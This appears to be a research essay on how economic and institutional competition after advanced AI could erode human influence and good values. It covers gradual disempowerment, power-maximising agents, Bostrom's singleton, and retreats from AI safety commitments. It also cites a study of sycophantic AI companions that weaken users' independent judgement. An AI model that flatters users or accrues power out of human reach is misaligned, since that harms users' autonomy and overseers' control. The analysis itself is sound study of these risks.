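A larger premium wouldn't delay this by much. If humans paid 20% extra for the good trait instead of 10%, the break-even share would fall from a sixth to an eleventh, but at the slower rate of growth the delay would be only three years longer. Slowing the growth of non-human spending, or making sure that people own more of what grows, would delay it far more.

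### Losing wages and keeping wealth

Human demand can persist after human work disappears. A retired person who lives on dividends still decides what to buy, even if AI agents do all the work. The strength of that demand depends on how much of the economy's income belongs to people.

At present, human customers get much of their money from wages. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages end up equal to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. This can happen without workers becoming poorer. If total wages stayed at 60 while the economy grew from 100 to 6,000, labour's share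 would fall from 60% to 1%.

Wages might give little warning of this. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can rise during much of the transition and then collapse before machines can do everything. Kulveit and colleagues base their own simplified model on these simulations.

People might still prefer human nurses, teachers or musicians, and Restrepo's model allows for some work to stay with humans. Such work would help people who own nothing earn a living from people who own a lot. But the money one person pays another was already under human control, so the payment doesn't raise the human share of the economy.

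Ownership would therefore have to replace wages as the main source of people's influence. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that once capital can fully replace labour, wealth will become ever more concentrated among those who start with the most and keep investing it, unless governments tax capital heavily and progressively, preferably across borders.

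A small difference in saving can lead to a large difference in wealth. Suppose that capital earns 20% a year, and that one owner spends a tenth of this income while another spends half. The first owner's wealth grows by 18% a year and the second's by 10%, so if they start equal, the first is about eight times as rich after 30 years. The same applies to people and AI agents that hold assets. If people spend their income on living well and the agents reinvest nearly everything, the human share of wealth falls even though nobody has taken anything from people.

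Heirs divide fortunes, waste them or give them away, and returns may fall as capital accumulates. These are reasons to doubt such forecasts about people's wealth, but they don't stop a fund run by software from growing, since it has no heirs. Concentration would also matter even if humans owned everything. If 100 people owned the whole economy, the human demand share would still be 100%, but the premium on any good trait would depend on what those 100 people liked.

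All this assumes that the law keeps protecting owners who contribute no work. The organiser's notes in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* conclude that the best plan so far still amounts to asking AI what to do and hoping that "property rights hold".

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues explain why property rights might not hold, even if no AI ever rebels. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them through votes and purchases, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and think. If AI can do those things better, these systems will no longer need people, and people's votes and purchases will probably have less influence too.

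Hendrycks argues that competition pushes firms to drop human checks, because those that keep them lose business. As AI companies grow, they can spend more on influencing politicians and public opinion, which can weaken the rules that might have protected human workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their earnings.

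The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

AI could also change what people want. Kulveit and colleagues expect many people to turn to AI companions, which offer unlimited patience and affection. After three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from their friends and family. Customers can select good agents only if their judgement is partly independent of those agents, and this finding suggests that flattery may weaken that independence.

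*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lose their power. This is a fair challenge to the more extreme versions, because data centres need reliable electricity, supply chains and political order, and AI companies need customers who can pay. A society where most households were losing their incomes might not provide these for long. But the objection casts more doubt on how far the process would go than on whether it would start.

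Another reply follows from Christiano's strategy-stealing argument. If every person had a capable and loyal AI, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them resist. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each AI with its user isn't enough. A loyal adviser might correctly tell a shareholder that her company will fail unless it removes humans from its decisions, and millions of shareholders could follow that advice and all regret the outcome. To avoid that, they would need an agreement with one another, which loyal AIs might help them reach. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of human influence.

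### Broad ownership and public purchasing

Broad ownership could keep the human demand share high and spread it among more people. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and pays most residents a yearly dividend. A country could set up a similar fund that holds shares in AI companies and data centres.

Such a fund would have to limit its payments to maintain its share of the world's capital. If its investments return 20% a year and the world's capital grows by 18%, it can pay out only about 2% of its value each year before that share shrinks. Voters may prefer larger dividends now. And countries without their own AI companies would have to buy foreign shares early, or depend on the generosity of countries that did.

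Governments can raise the average premium for honest agents through their own purchasing. Suppose private buyers pay 5% extra for agents with independently verified honesty, and a government that makes a quarter of all human-directed purchases pays 25% extra. The average premium rises from 5% to 10%. If honesty carries a 2% cost in the rest of the market, the share of demand that humans must direct for honest agents to stay competitive falls from 29% to 17%. Governments could also pay for audits that private customers can't afford, and their requirements often become standard for other buyers.

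But a government can spend only what it can tax or borrow, and it sometimes buys things its citizens wouldn't want. A police force looking for an AI agent to run its surveillance might pay extra for one that never objects to an order.

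## Which good values stay costly under any institution?

A government that pays extra for honest agents covers part of what their honesty costs them, but money can't do the same for every good value. Carlsmith lists ways in which good values might lose to others even if nobody wasted anything by mistake:

- Rivals may gain speed by burning resources that good agents want to keep.
- Rivals may lie, cheat and steal where good agents refuse to.
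- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny.
- Good agents may have frail human beings to protect.
- Rivals may not care what their successors value, which saves them the effort of checking.
- People may find some values easier to take up than others.
- Agents that never stop to reflect may move faster, even if they would regret the results.

Some of these burdens can be postponed until the competition is over, and other people can bear some of the rest. No compensation would settle the remaining conflicts. The table is a rough classification, and several entries depend on circumstances.

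| Source of the disadvantage | Can the cost wait? | Can other people pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving resources that rivals burn | Mostly | Only if the rivals have a price |
| Refusing to lie or exploit | No | Yes |
| Avoiding strategies that cause suffering | No | Yes, but the rivals' victims still suffer |
| Protecting frail people | Rarely | Yes |
| Checking what successors value | No | Yes |
| Losing people to catchier values | No | In part |
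| Stopping to reflect | Sometimes | In part |

### Costs that can wait

An agent can put off acting on a value if it could do exactly what its rivals do until the race ends, and then still want what it cared about and be able to get most of it. Shulman's settlers can do this, because they can fill their galaxies with happy people after the race. This doesn't work for honesty, because a settler who lies for a thousand years has still told those lies, even if he is honest afterwards.

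Checking successors fails for a different reason. An agent that skips the checks to save time may produce successors that see no reason to do them later.

Whether reflection puts a group at a competitive disadvantage depends on the decision. A space fleet can decide during its journey whether to build cities or nature reserves when it arrives, as long as it carries equipment that suits both. But it has to decide whether to launch before it leaves, so reflecting on that question delays the launch. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk worries that a race to launch would also make it harder to put safeguards everywhere against dangers such as vacuum decay.

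### Costs that other people can pay

A payment solves the problem if it lets an agent act on its value and grow as fast as its rivals, and leaves the agent with no remaining objection. Suppose two mining colonies are the same size. One is run entirely by machines. The other also houses people, and providing their air, water and hospitals reduces its growth by a tenth. It can't suspend the air supply until the competition is over, but it could keep up if somebody covered the expense.

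A tax on the machine colony could do this. Let g be the rivals' growth rate, c the fraction of growth that a value costs its holders, and x the holders' share of all resources. A tax at rate t on the rivals' growth leaves them growing at g(1 − t). It raises tg(1 − x), which adds tg(1 − x)/x to the holders' growth rate. The two sides grow equally fast when

g(1 − t) = g(1 − c) + tg(1 − x)/x

which simplifies to

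t = cx

For the colonies, c is 10% and x is 50%, so the tax is 5%. If each colony owns 100 and g is 20% a year, the machine colony gains 20 before tax and the inhabited one gains 18. The tax moves 1 from the machine colony to the inhabited one, so both gain 19. If there are untaxed machine colonies outside the scheme, everyone in it grows 5% more slowly than they do.

| Holders' share of resources | Tax if the value costs 10% of growth | Tax if it costs 50% |
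|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 45% |

Supporting a small community costs each taxpayer little because many others contribute. But the tax only keeps each community's share of resources constant, so a community with 1% stays at 1%.

Small communities would also have little reason to cut costs if doing so also lowered the tax. Holders with 1% of resources who halved their costs from 10% to 5% would raise their growth only from 99.9% of g to 99.95%. A fixed payment based on typical costs would let them keep what they saved.

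The tax office also has to know who qualifies. The machine colony might house one caretaker and claim the subsidy. This fraud is fairly easy to stop because inspectors can count people and measure the air they breathe. Honesty is harder to reward because inspectors can't count the lies a firm never told, so fines for lying usually work better than rewards for honesty.

Within limits, money can even make up for people converting to the other side. Suppose that 1% of the inhabited colony's resources move to the machine colony each year because some inhabitants adopt the machine colony's values and take their property with them. The tax would have to double to 10% to keep the two colonies equal. If more people left each year, the tax would have to keep rising, and it would not change their minds.

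### Bostrom's tax and subsidy

Bostrom proposes such a scheme for his outsourcing scenario. He would tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep the capacities that make life worthwhile. He prefers this to a ban because many tasks are best outsourced. If outsourcing saved a mind 50 on its accounts and 2 on its conversation, a tax of 5 on each would mean that it still saved money by outsourcing its accounts but lost money by outsourcing its conversation.

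Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that voluntary spending would be enough to support such minds without a tax. A believer in free markets might argue that people who value these minds could spend their own money on them, just as people today decide for themselves how much to consume and how much to invest.

Property rights may fail. Very powerful agents might rob the others in a coup or through a series of small assaults, or they might influence governments to pass laws in their favour. The victims could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they took, because they are less productive. Even perfect protection for existing property would leave unclaimed space to whoever got there first.

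Values may also drift, so that the descendants of people who cared about play or friendship stop caring. Bostrom suggests that "safety pacts" might help. Before altering its own mind, an agent would give someone it trusts the power to reverse any changes its earlier self would have rejected. An upload could appoint a copy of itself. Such pacts would make drift less likely, but agents that skipped them would still save time.

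His remaining reason is that the survival of worthwhile lives is a public good, which people tend to leave others to pay for.

The public-good argument seems to make the best case of the three for a tax. The danger of robbery calls for better policing first, and agents strong enough to buy favourable laws could also buy the tax's repeal. Drift is a reason to support the people who keep the old values, but also to find out why others gave them up.

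### Paying rivals to stop

Compensating those who act on good values doesn't stop their rivals from hurting others. Suppose half of all factories run on digital minds that suffer, and the other half give up a tenth of their growth to avoid this. Compensation funded by a 5% tax would let the humane factories keep up. That would satisfy an owner who only wanted to avoid causing suffering personally, but half of all factories would still use minds that suffer.

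A larger payment could end the suffering if the other owners care only about profit. If switching methods would cost them 10 and the public would pay 50 to stop the suffering, any price between 10 and 50 leaves both sides better off. Britain made a similar payment in the 1830s, giving slave owners £20 million as part of abolishing slavery in most of its empire. The people they had enslaved received nothing. A ban without compensation would have been fairer, but it would have required enough power to overcome the owners' resistance.

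Whether money can remove a conflict therefore depends on whether the rivals would stop for less than stopping is worth to everyone else. A factory owner probably would, but a sadist who ran the factory for the sake of the suffering might not, because the sadist values the suffering that other people want to prevent.

### Why power-maximisers are the hardest case

Power-maximisers resemble the sadist in this respect, but unlike the sadist's, their values can also make them more competitive. Suppose a fleet reaches a galaxy worth 100 to people who want to live there. The fleet could burn the galaxy as fuel to travel faster and claim an extra 10 elsewhere.

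A fleet that wanted raw material for paperclips wouldn't burn the galaxy, since it would lose 100 to gain 10. A fleet that cared only about speed would value the galaxy only as fuel, so it would leave the galaxy alone in return for 11 units of fuel from elsewhere. The settlers would then be 89 better off than if the galaxy had burned. But a fleet that also valued the burning itself at 100 would want more than 110, which is more than any settler would give.

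Even the deal at 11 has drawbacks. The fleet will spend the payment on going faster, and other people will learn that they can get payments by threatening to burn galaxies.

In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, a podcast interview recorded after his talk, Carlsmith speaks of a worse bargaining position, which doesn't necessarily rule out a bargain. He now uses "locust" as a loose term for agents that value useful things, such as power, for their own sake, and he expects some of them to be more open to compromise than others. The definition matters because an agent that wanted to own as much as possible for as long as possible would have good reason to sign a treaty against burning galaxies. Only an agent that values the speed or the burning itself is hard to bargain with.

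Even then, decent agents may be useful as allies, since power-maximisers also compete with one another. Bostrom points out that eudaemonic agents need not all be on the same side in a war over resources. Agents with different values might form alliances, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an ally. Some eudaemonic agents could then end up safe in the winning coalition. He calls this a costly and risky detour, and it would not help anyone with nothing to contribute to the war.

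If no bargain works, only force can restrain a power-maximiser. Carlsmith compares cooperating with one to cooperating with a leopard, which will not cooperate in return.

Nobody knows whether such agents would appear. Carlsmith admits that he cheats a little by choosing whichever rival does best against good values. It would be surprising if good values could hold their own against every possible rival, but the actual competition may never produce the one that does best against them. Competitors also have no single ranking, because the winner can depend on the environment. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Good values might therefore beat some rivals that defeat other rivals.

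He still sees a steady pull towards power-maximising, even if nobody intends it. Someone who wants money for her family may gradually come to want it for its own sake. She then spends less and reinvests more, which makes her slightly more like a power-maximiser. She would do very well in the economy that Trammell and Patel describe.

### How bad would their world be?

Carlsmith thinks it may be too bleak to expect that a world of power-maximisers would contain nothing of value, or a great deal of suffering, as people usually fear. On Forethought's podcast, he notes that real locusts and cancers are poor long-term competitors because they don't plan. A serious power-maximiser would have to build spaceships and understand the universe extremely well.

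A listener at the talk objected that a superintelligence might find it most efficient to release a simple blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith accepted that this was possible but doubted that a blight would do well for long against clever rivals that kept presenting it with new problems.

How comforting this is depends on what else comes with intelligence. Consciousness might be a basic feature of any mind that can model the world, itself and its own thoughts. If so, competition couldn't easily remove it, and a world of power-maximisers would be full of conscious experience. Carlsmith considers this an open question.

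Consciousness alone would not make a world of power-maximisers good, because conscious lives can go well or badly. If unconscious machinery scores 0 and conscious power-maximisers are equally likely to score +40 or −40, a higher chance that they are conscious makes both extremes more likely but leaves the average at 0. Optimism requires a reason to think that their lives would go well. Perhaps pleasure comes with getting what one wants, so successful power-maximisers would enjoy themselves. Carlsmith finds this harder to believe than the claim about consciousness.

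He is doubtful about beauty and love too. He doesn't find missiles very beautiful even though they work well, whereas some people think beauty follows from function, as in a gazelle. Cooperation would probably survive because it is useful, but that would not protect the weak.

There is more hope for diversity. A universe of paperclips repels people partly because it is all the same. Power-maximisers that kept adapting to one another might form something like an ecosystem, with many constantly changing strategies. But they would still have wars, and the comparison with nature will not much reassure anyone who believes that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life.

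The podcast's host also raised the possibility that minds this intelligent would discover what is truly good. Carlsmith replied that knowing it might not be enough. If caring about goodness slowed an agent even slightly, selection would favour agents that cared less. He compared this to mathematics, where being right usually makes an agent more powerful. But if being wrong about one branch gave an advantage, strong enough selection would produce brilliant minds that were wrong about that branch. A winner with no rivals might be free to reflect, but selection might already have removed its wish to do good.

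The host also pointed out that competition has produced many good things so far. Carlsmith answered with a story about three fish. A small fish creates a middle-sized one, which is glad to exist and may think well of the process that made it. But if the middle-sized fish lets the process continue, the next fish will be big enough to eat it.

### Should anyone limit the competition?

Carlsmith concludes that a world of power-maximisers might be acceptable but could plausibly be very bad. He therefore thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from agents with power-maximising values. This could mean forbidding anyone to create such agents, or limiting settlement, reproduction, military power or technical progress.

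These measures frighten him. He compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A body with the power to forbid dangerous values could become totalitarian, or protect incumbents from newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. On Forethought's podcast, he adds that competition keeps institutions accountable, and that we still have a great deal to learn about morality. He doesn't want to freeze the world as it is, and would like bargains to include even the agents that others see as locusts, where possible.

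A listener suggested a narrow restraint that would allow every kind of value except power-maximising. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if the other disadvantages on his list were manageable, but said someone would first have to check whether they are. Taxes and courts might make several of them manageable.

The best reply to Carlsmith is that strong defences could make even a narrow ban unnecessary. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competitive pressures: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defence. With strong defences, decent people could leave power-maximisers alone, and nobody would need the authority to decide which values may exist. But defences wouldn't stop the race for unclaimed galaxies, or help anyone rescue minds suffering in the power-maximisers' territory.

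As a middle course, a government can regulate conduct without asking what anyone values. It could ban the burning of stars, for example, or divide up unclaimed space before anyone leaves. Such rules would bind a power-maximiser and a paperclip-maker alike, much as laws against violence already limit how firms may compete. Regulating conduct seems a better place to start than banning values, because inspectors can observe conduct more easily than motives. But the rules work only where inspectors can reach, so people would still have to check a probe's values before launching it.

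## What selects the institutions themselves?

A rule helps good values only among the agents it binds. In the tax scheme that let the inhabited mining colony keep pace with the machine colony, every taxed colony grew 5% more slowly than untaxed colonies. Bostrom expects any local protection for good values to create a similar disadvantage. If a single state adopted his tax on outsourcing, less scrupulous states would outgrow it unless the tax also happened to maximise the state's output, and selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level".

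Second-order selection is selection among the institutions, states or firms that set the rules, rather than among the agents under those rules. If a humane society grows at 4.75% a year and its rivals grow at 5%, its relative size halves about every 280 years. Its citizens might never notice, because their own economy would grow about 500,000-fold in that time. If economies doubled every year, a growth rate 5% below that of its rivals would halve the society's relative size in about 20 years. Bostrom adds that a state that foresees this may drop its humane policies long before anyone overtakes it.

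Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such policies indefinitely, because it has no outside competitors. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that people everywhere shared and enforced. It could leave most of life unregulated, but it would have to stop challengers from emerging within it. For distant colonies, he suggests building every probe to want to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to its descendants.

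A singleton ends the competition between powers, but that competition may already have decided who controls the singleton. If the most ruthless state wins and shuts everyone else out, good values are worse off than before, because nothing is left to remove the winner. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he treats which policies to pursue today as a separate question.

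### Selection at two levels

The Price equation can show when selection among groups outweighs selection inside them. Divide a population into groups of equal size, such as states or firms, and suppose that successors keep their predecessors' values. The covariance term then splits in two:

Δz̄ = Cov(W_g, Z_g) / W̄ + E[Cov_g(w, z)] / W̄

Here W_g is the average fitness in group g and Z_g is the group's average for the trait. The first term on the right-hand side measures whether groups with more of the trait grow faster. The second is the covariance between fitness and the trait within each group, averaged over all groups.

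Suppose an honest agent's fitness is 0.1 lower than that of a deceiver in the same group, but everyone does better in a group with more honest agents. An agent's fitness is 1 − 0.1z + 0.3Z_g, where z is 1 for an honest agent and 0 for a deceiver, and Z_g is the fraction of the agent's group that is honest. There are two groups of equal size, and half of the population is honest. Whether honesty spreads depends on how the honest agents are distributed between the groups.

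| Honest share in each group | Selection between groups | Selection within groups | Honest share of everyone after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | −0.025 | 47.7% |
| 60% and 40% | +0.002 | −0.024 | 48.0% |
| 80% and 20% | +0.018 | −0.016 | 50.2% |
| 90% and 10% | +0.032 | −0.009 | 52.1% |

The two middle columns give the covariances before division by mean fitness, which is 1.1. Honesty spreads when more than c/b of the trait's total variance lies between groups, where c is the fitness an agent loses by being honest (0.1) and b is the fitness it gains from living in a wholly honest group instead of a wholly dishonest one (0.3). Here the threshold is one third.

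In the bottom row, honesty declines within both groups, from 90% to 89.2% in one and from 10% to 9.1% in the other. It rises overall only because the more honest group grows faster. The honest share of the whole population peaks at about 66% after 12 generations, then falls because most agents by then live in the group that was once 90% honest, where the share of deceivers is still growing.

A law that fined deceivers 0.1 would stop this by removing the selection within groups. Then only the growth of whole groups would matter, and honest groups grow faster. Bostrom's objection concerns values that make a whole group grow more slowly. A group's laws can protect such a value from competition among its members, but not from competition with other groups.

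### Choosing to be punished

Groups can also grow because people join them. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which people chose between two sets of rules. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues described its design and repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023).

The original experiment had 84 players in seven groups of 12, and each group played 30 rounds. In every round, players first chose one of two institutions. They then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their institution's pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it evenly among that institution's members. If all 12 chose the same institution, a player got back only about 0.13 of each token contributed, so each player earned the most by contributing nothing.

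Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In one institution, players kept them. In the other, players saw what each member had contributed and could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Share of players, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
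| Average contribution, first round | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

According to the abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes, the whole population moved to the sanctioning institution. That slightly overstates the shift, which was still very large. By the end, members of the sanctioning institution were earning almost 52 tokens, the maximum possible under full cooperation.

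Lo Iacono and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. Five of the seven laboratories met all the success criteria the researchers had registered in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, players who chose sanctions didn't earn significantly more than the others. The researchers warn that people outside Europe might behave differently, and that the costs of punishing in the game are fairly arbitrary.

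The sanctioning institution also did badly at first. In every laboratory, its members earned less than the others in the first round because they spent tokens on punishing each other and cooperation had not yet raised their earnings. The players could absorb these losses because each began with 1,000 tokens to protect them from bankruptcy. A state with aggressive neighbours might not survive similar early losses.

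### What punishment can and can't select for

Punishment can sustain bad rules as well as good ones, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, showed in a 1992 model. If most members of a group punish anyone who breaks a rule and anyone who fails to punish, and the penalties are heavy enough, then obeying and punishing become each member's best choice, whatever the rule requires. The rule might be to share food in a famine or to bind girls' feet. Punishment can therefore protect almost any norm from selection within the group, and selection between groups can then act on a wide range of norms.

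Someone also has to do the punishing. In a group of 12, a player gains about 17 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. Other members have to spend six tokens on punishment to cancel that gain, and those who contribute but never punish benefit from the group's better behavior without spending any. In the experiments, only about a fifth of high contributors punished low contributors. Punishers are at their greatest disadvantage when the institution is new. Their disadvantage shrinks once nearly everyone contributes, because they seldom have anyone to punish.

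The larger limitation is that the sanctioning institution won because it made its members richer. The players never had to choose between higher earnings and, say, looking after a thirteenth person who couldn't contribute. The experiment is good evidence that selection between institutions can favour cooperation, but it provides little evidence about values that lower a group's output.

The institutions people choose also depend on what they want. Frey and Atkisson (2019), in *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes*, modelled agents that choose which game to play as well as how to play it. Agents that cared only about their own absolute payoff were indifferent to inequality. Those that wanted to do better than their opponent sought out unequal games, and those that wanted their group to beat other groups sought out equal ones. These preferences led to very different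 institutions in the long run. Laboratory players have reason to care about absolute payoffs because they take home whatever they earn, whereas governments that fear invasion have to care about being ahead.

### Competition between states

Political scientists once explained wars and alliances mainly by the kinds of states involved. In *The Second Image Reversed* (1978), Peter Gourevitch instead treated a country's domestic structure as a possible consequence of international politics. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe apply a similar idea to technology in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024).

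At a workshop in July 2025, MacInnes presented the argument that institutions undergo selection because they affect how well a society competes, as well as how well its people live. According to this argument, if competition is strong enough, even a technology that looks harmless can make life worse if it gives an advantage to institutions that limit people's welfare (notes in Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*).

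An invented case shows how this could happen. A state spends 10% of its output on health care and schools. While people do all the work, this makes them 15% more productive, so the state's remaining output is 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 times that of a rival that spends nothing on them. Then machines take over two-thirds of the work in both countries. Both become richer, but health care and schools now raise total output by only about 5%. After paying for them, the first state has 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times its rival's output, so the machines have made it less competitive even though nobody designed them to do harm.

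Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. His reaction is understandable, because the premises are hard to deny and the conclusion is only that this can happen. Whether it will happen depends on how strong the competition is and how much a state still gains from healthy, educated and willing citizens. Advanced AI would reduce that gain, according to Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment.

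The next speaker, Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave what the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls a direct rebuttal. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies become more common. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell argued that competition can have equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states.

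Having fewer states could help protect welfare because there are fewer that might abandon their citizens to gain an advantage. If each state has a 5% chance per decade of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two states and 64% with 20. Two states can also watch each other closely, and each knows that the other will respond if it cuts welfare to pay for weapons. But an equilibrium that preserves welfare may exist alongside others that don't, and two states may settle into one of those. Patell's result counters the claim that competition must degrade welfare, but the argument made by MacInnes and his co-authors requires only that it can.

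### Two retreats in 2026

Bostrom's point about anticipation matters most for companies that move quickly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, had included a pledge to pause AI development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

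That argument has some force. If one company pauses and the others don't slow down, it gives up influence and may not make anyone safer. But a company with a long lead can pause without losing much, so the pledge mattered most when rivals were close. Anthropic withdrew it for that case, and the newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. If every developer accepts the argument, each will keep going because of the others, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

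No rival had put Anthropic out of business. The company altered its own policy, so the change appears in the transmission term of the Price equation. Expected selection had an effect before any selection took place. But one company's decision can't show how common this is, and a company may have reasons it doesn't state.

The European Union's retreat is harder to interpret. Its AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. A law that came into force that July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One reason was concern about European competitiveness, but another was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, which would have been a problem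 even without foreign rivals.

The same law banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, starting in December 2026. Most companies lose little by obeying those bans, whereas the high-risk duties require a lot of testing and paperwork. Second-order selection would predict roughly this pattern, since it acts against protections in proportion to how much they slow growth. But legislators might also have treated sexual abuse as more urgent.

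### How a costly institution can last

Many institutions that make societies less competitive survive today, perhaps because competition between societies is unusually weak. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi calls the present the "dreamtime", Robin Hanson's term, because economies are temporarily growing faster than populations and societies can survive making choices that don't help them compete, such as banning genetic engineering or having few children.

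An institution that slows growth in one way can make up for it in another. The humane society that grows at 4.75% needs another quarter of a percentage point to match its rivals. If people preferred to live there, it could close the gap by attracting one newcomer a year for every 400 residents, as long as the newcomers were as productive as everyone else. Migration is also the mechanism in Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment. It works only if people are free to leave their own countries, and it fails if machines do all the work, because newcomers would then add little to output.

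Members of a humane bloc could instead refuse to trade with outsiders. Suppose access to the whole world market adds one percentage point to a society's growth, and access to half of it adds half a point. If humane societies make up 80% of the world economy and trade only with each other, they grow at 4.75 + 0.8 = 5.55%, while the outsiders grow at 5 + 0.2 = 5.2%. But if they make up 30%, they grow at 5.05% and the outsiders at 5.7%, so the boycott widens their disadvantage. In this example, exclusion puts them ahead only if they make up more than 62.5% of the world economy.

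A smaller bloc can do better by setting conditions on goods instead of cutting off whole countries. The EU's AI rules apply to foreign companies that sell AI systems there. A foreign firm therefore can't undercut European ones in Europe by ignoring the rules, though it keeps its advantage everywhere else.

Strong defence can let a slower-growing society keep what it has even after rivals outgrow it, but its share of the world's resources still shrinks. To prevent that, the leading powers would have to agree to bear the same burden, though not every country would need to join at once. Suppose the members control 90% of the world's resources and grow at 4.75% a year, while the outsiders grow at 5%. The outsiders would need about 880 years to catch up, or 63 years if economies doubled every year. Members would have that long to persuade or pay the outsiders to join, or to restrict what they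 can buy.

Such an agreement could count as a singleton on Bostrom's broad definition if it were stable and could settle disputes among its members. His claim that only a singleton can control evolution is therefore less demanding than it sounds, because the members could keep their own governments and disagree about nearly everything else. They would still have to prevent cheating, since each member would grow faster if it dropped the burden while the others kept it, and could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to seize power. Bostrom thinks better surveillance and lie detection could make a singleton easier to form, but both would also help a government that wanted to turn the agreement into a tyranny. Members could reduce that danger by relying on narrow treaty inspectors of the kind Forethought suggests and giving no single member control of them.
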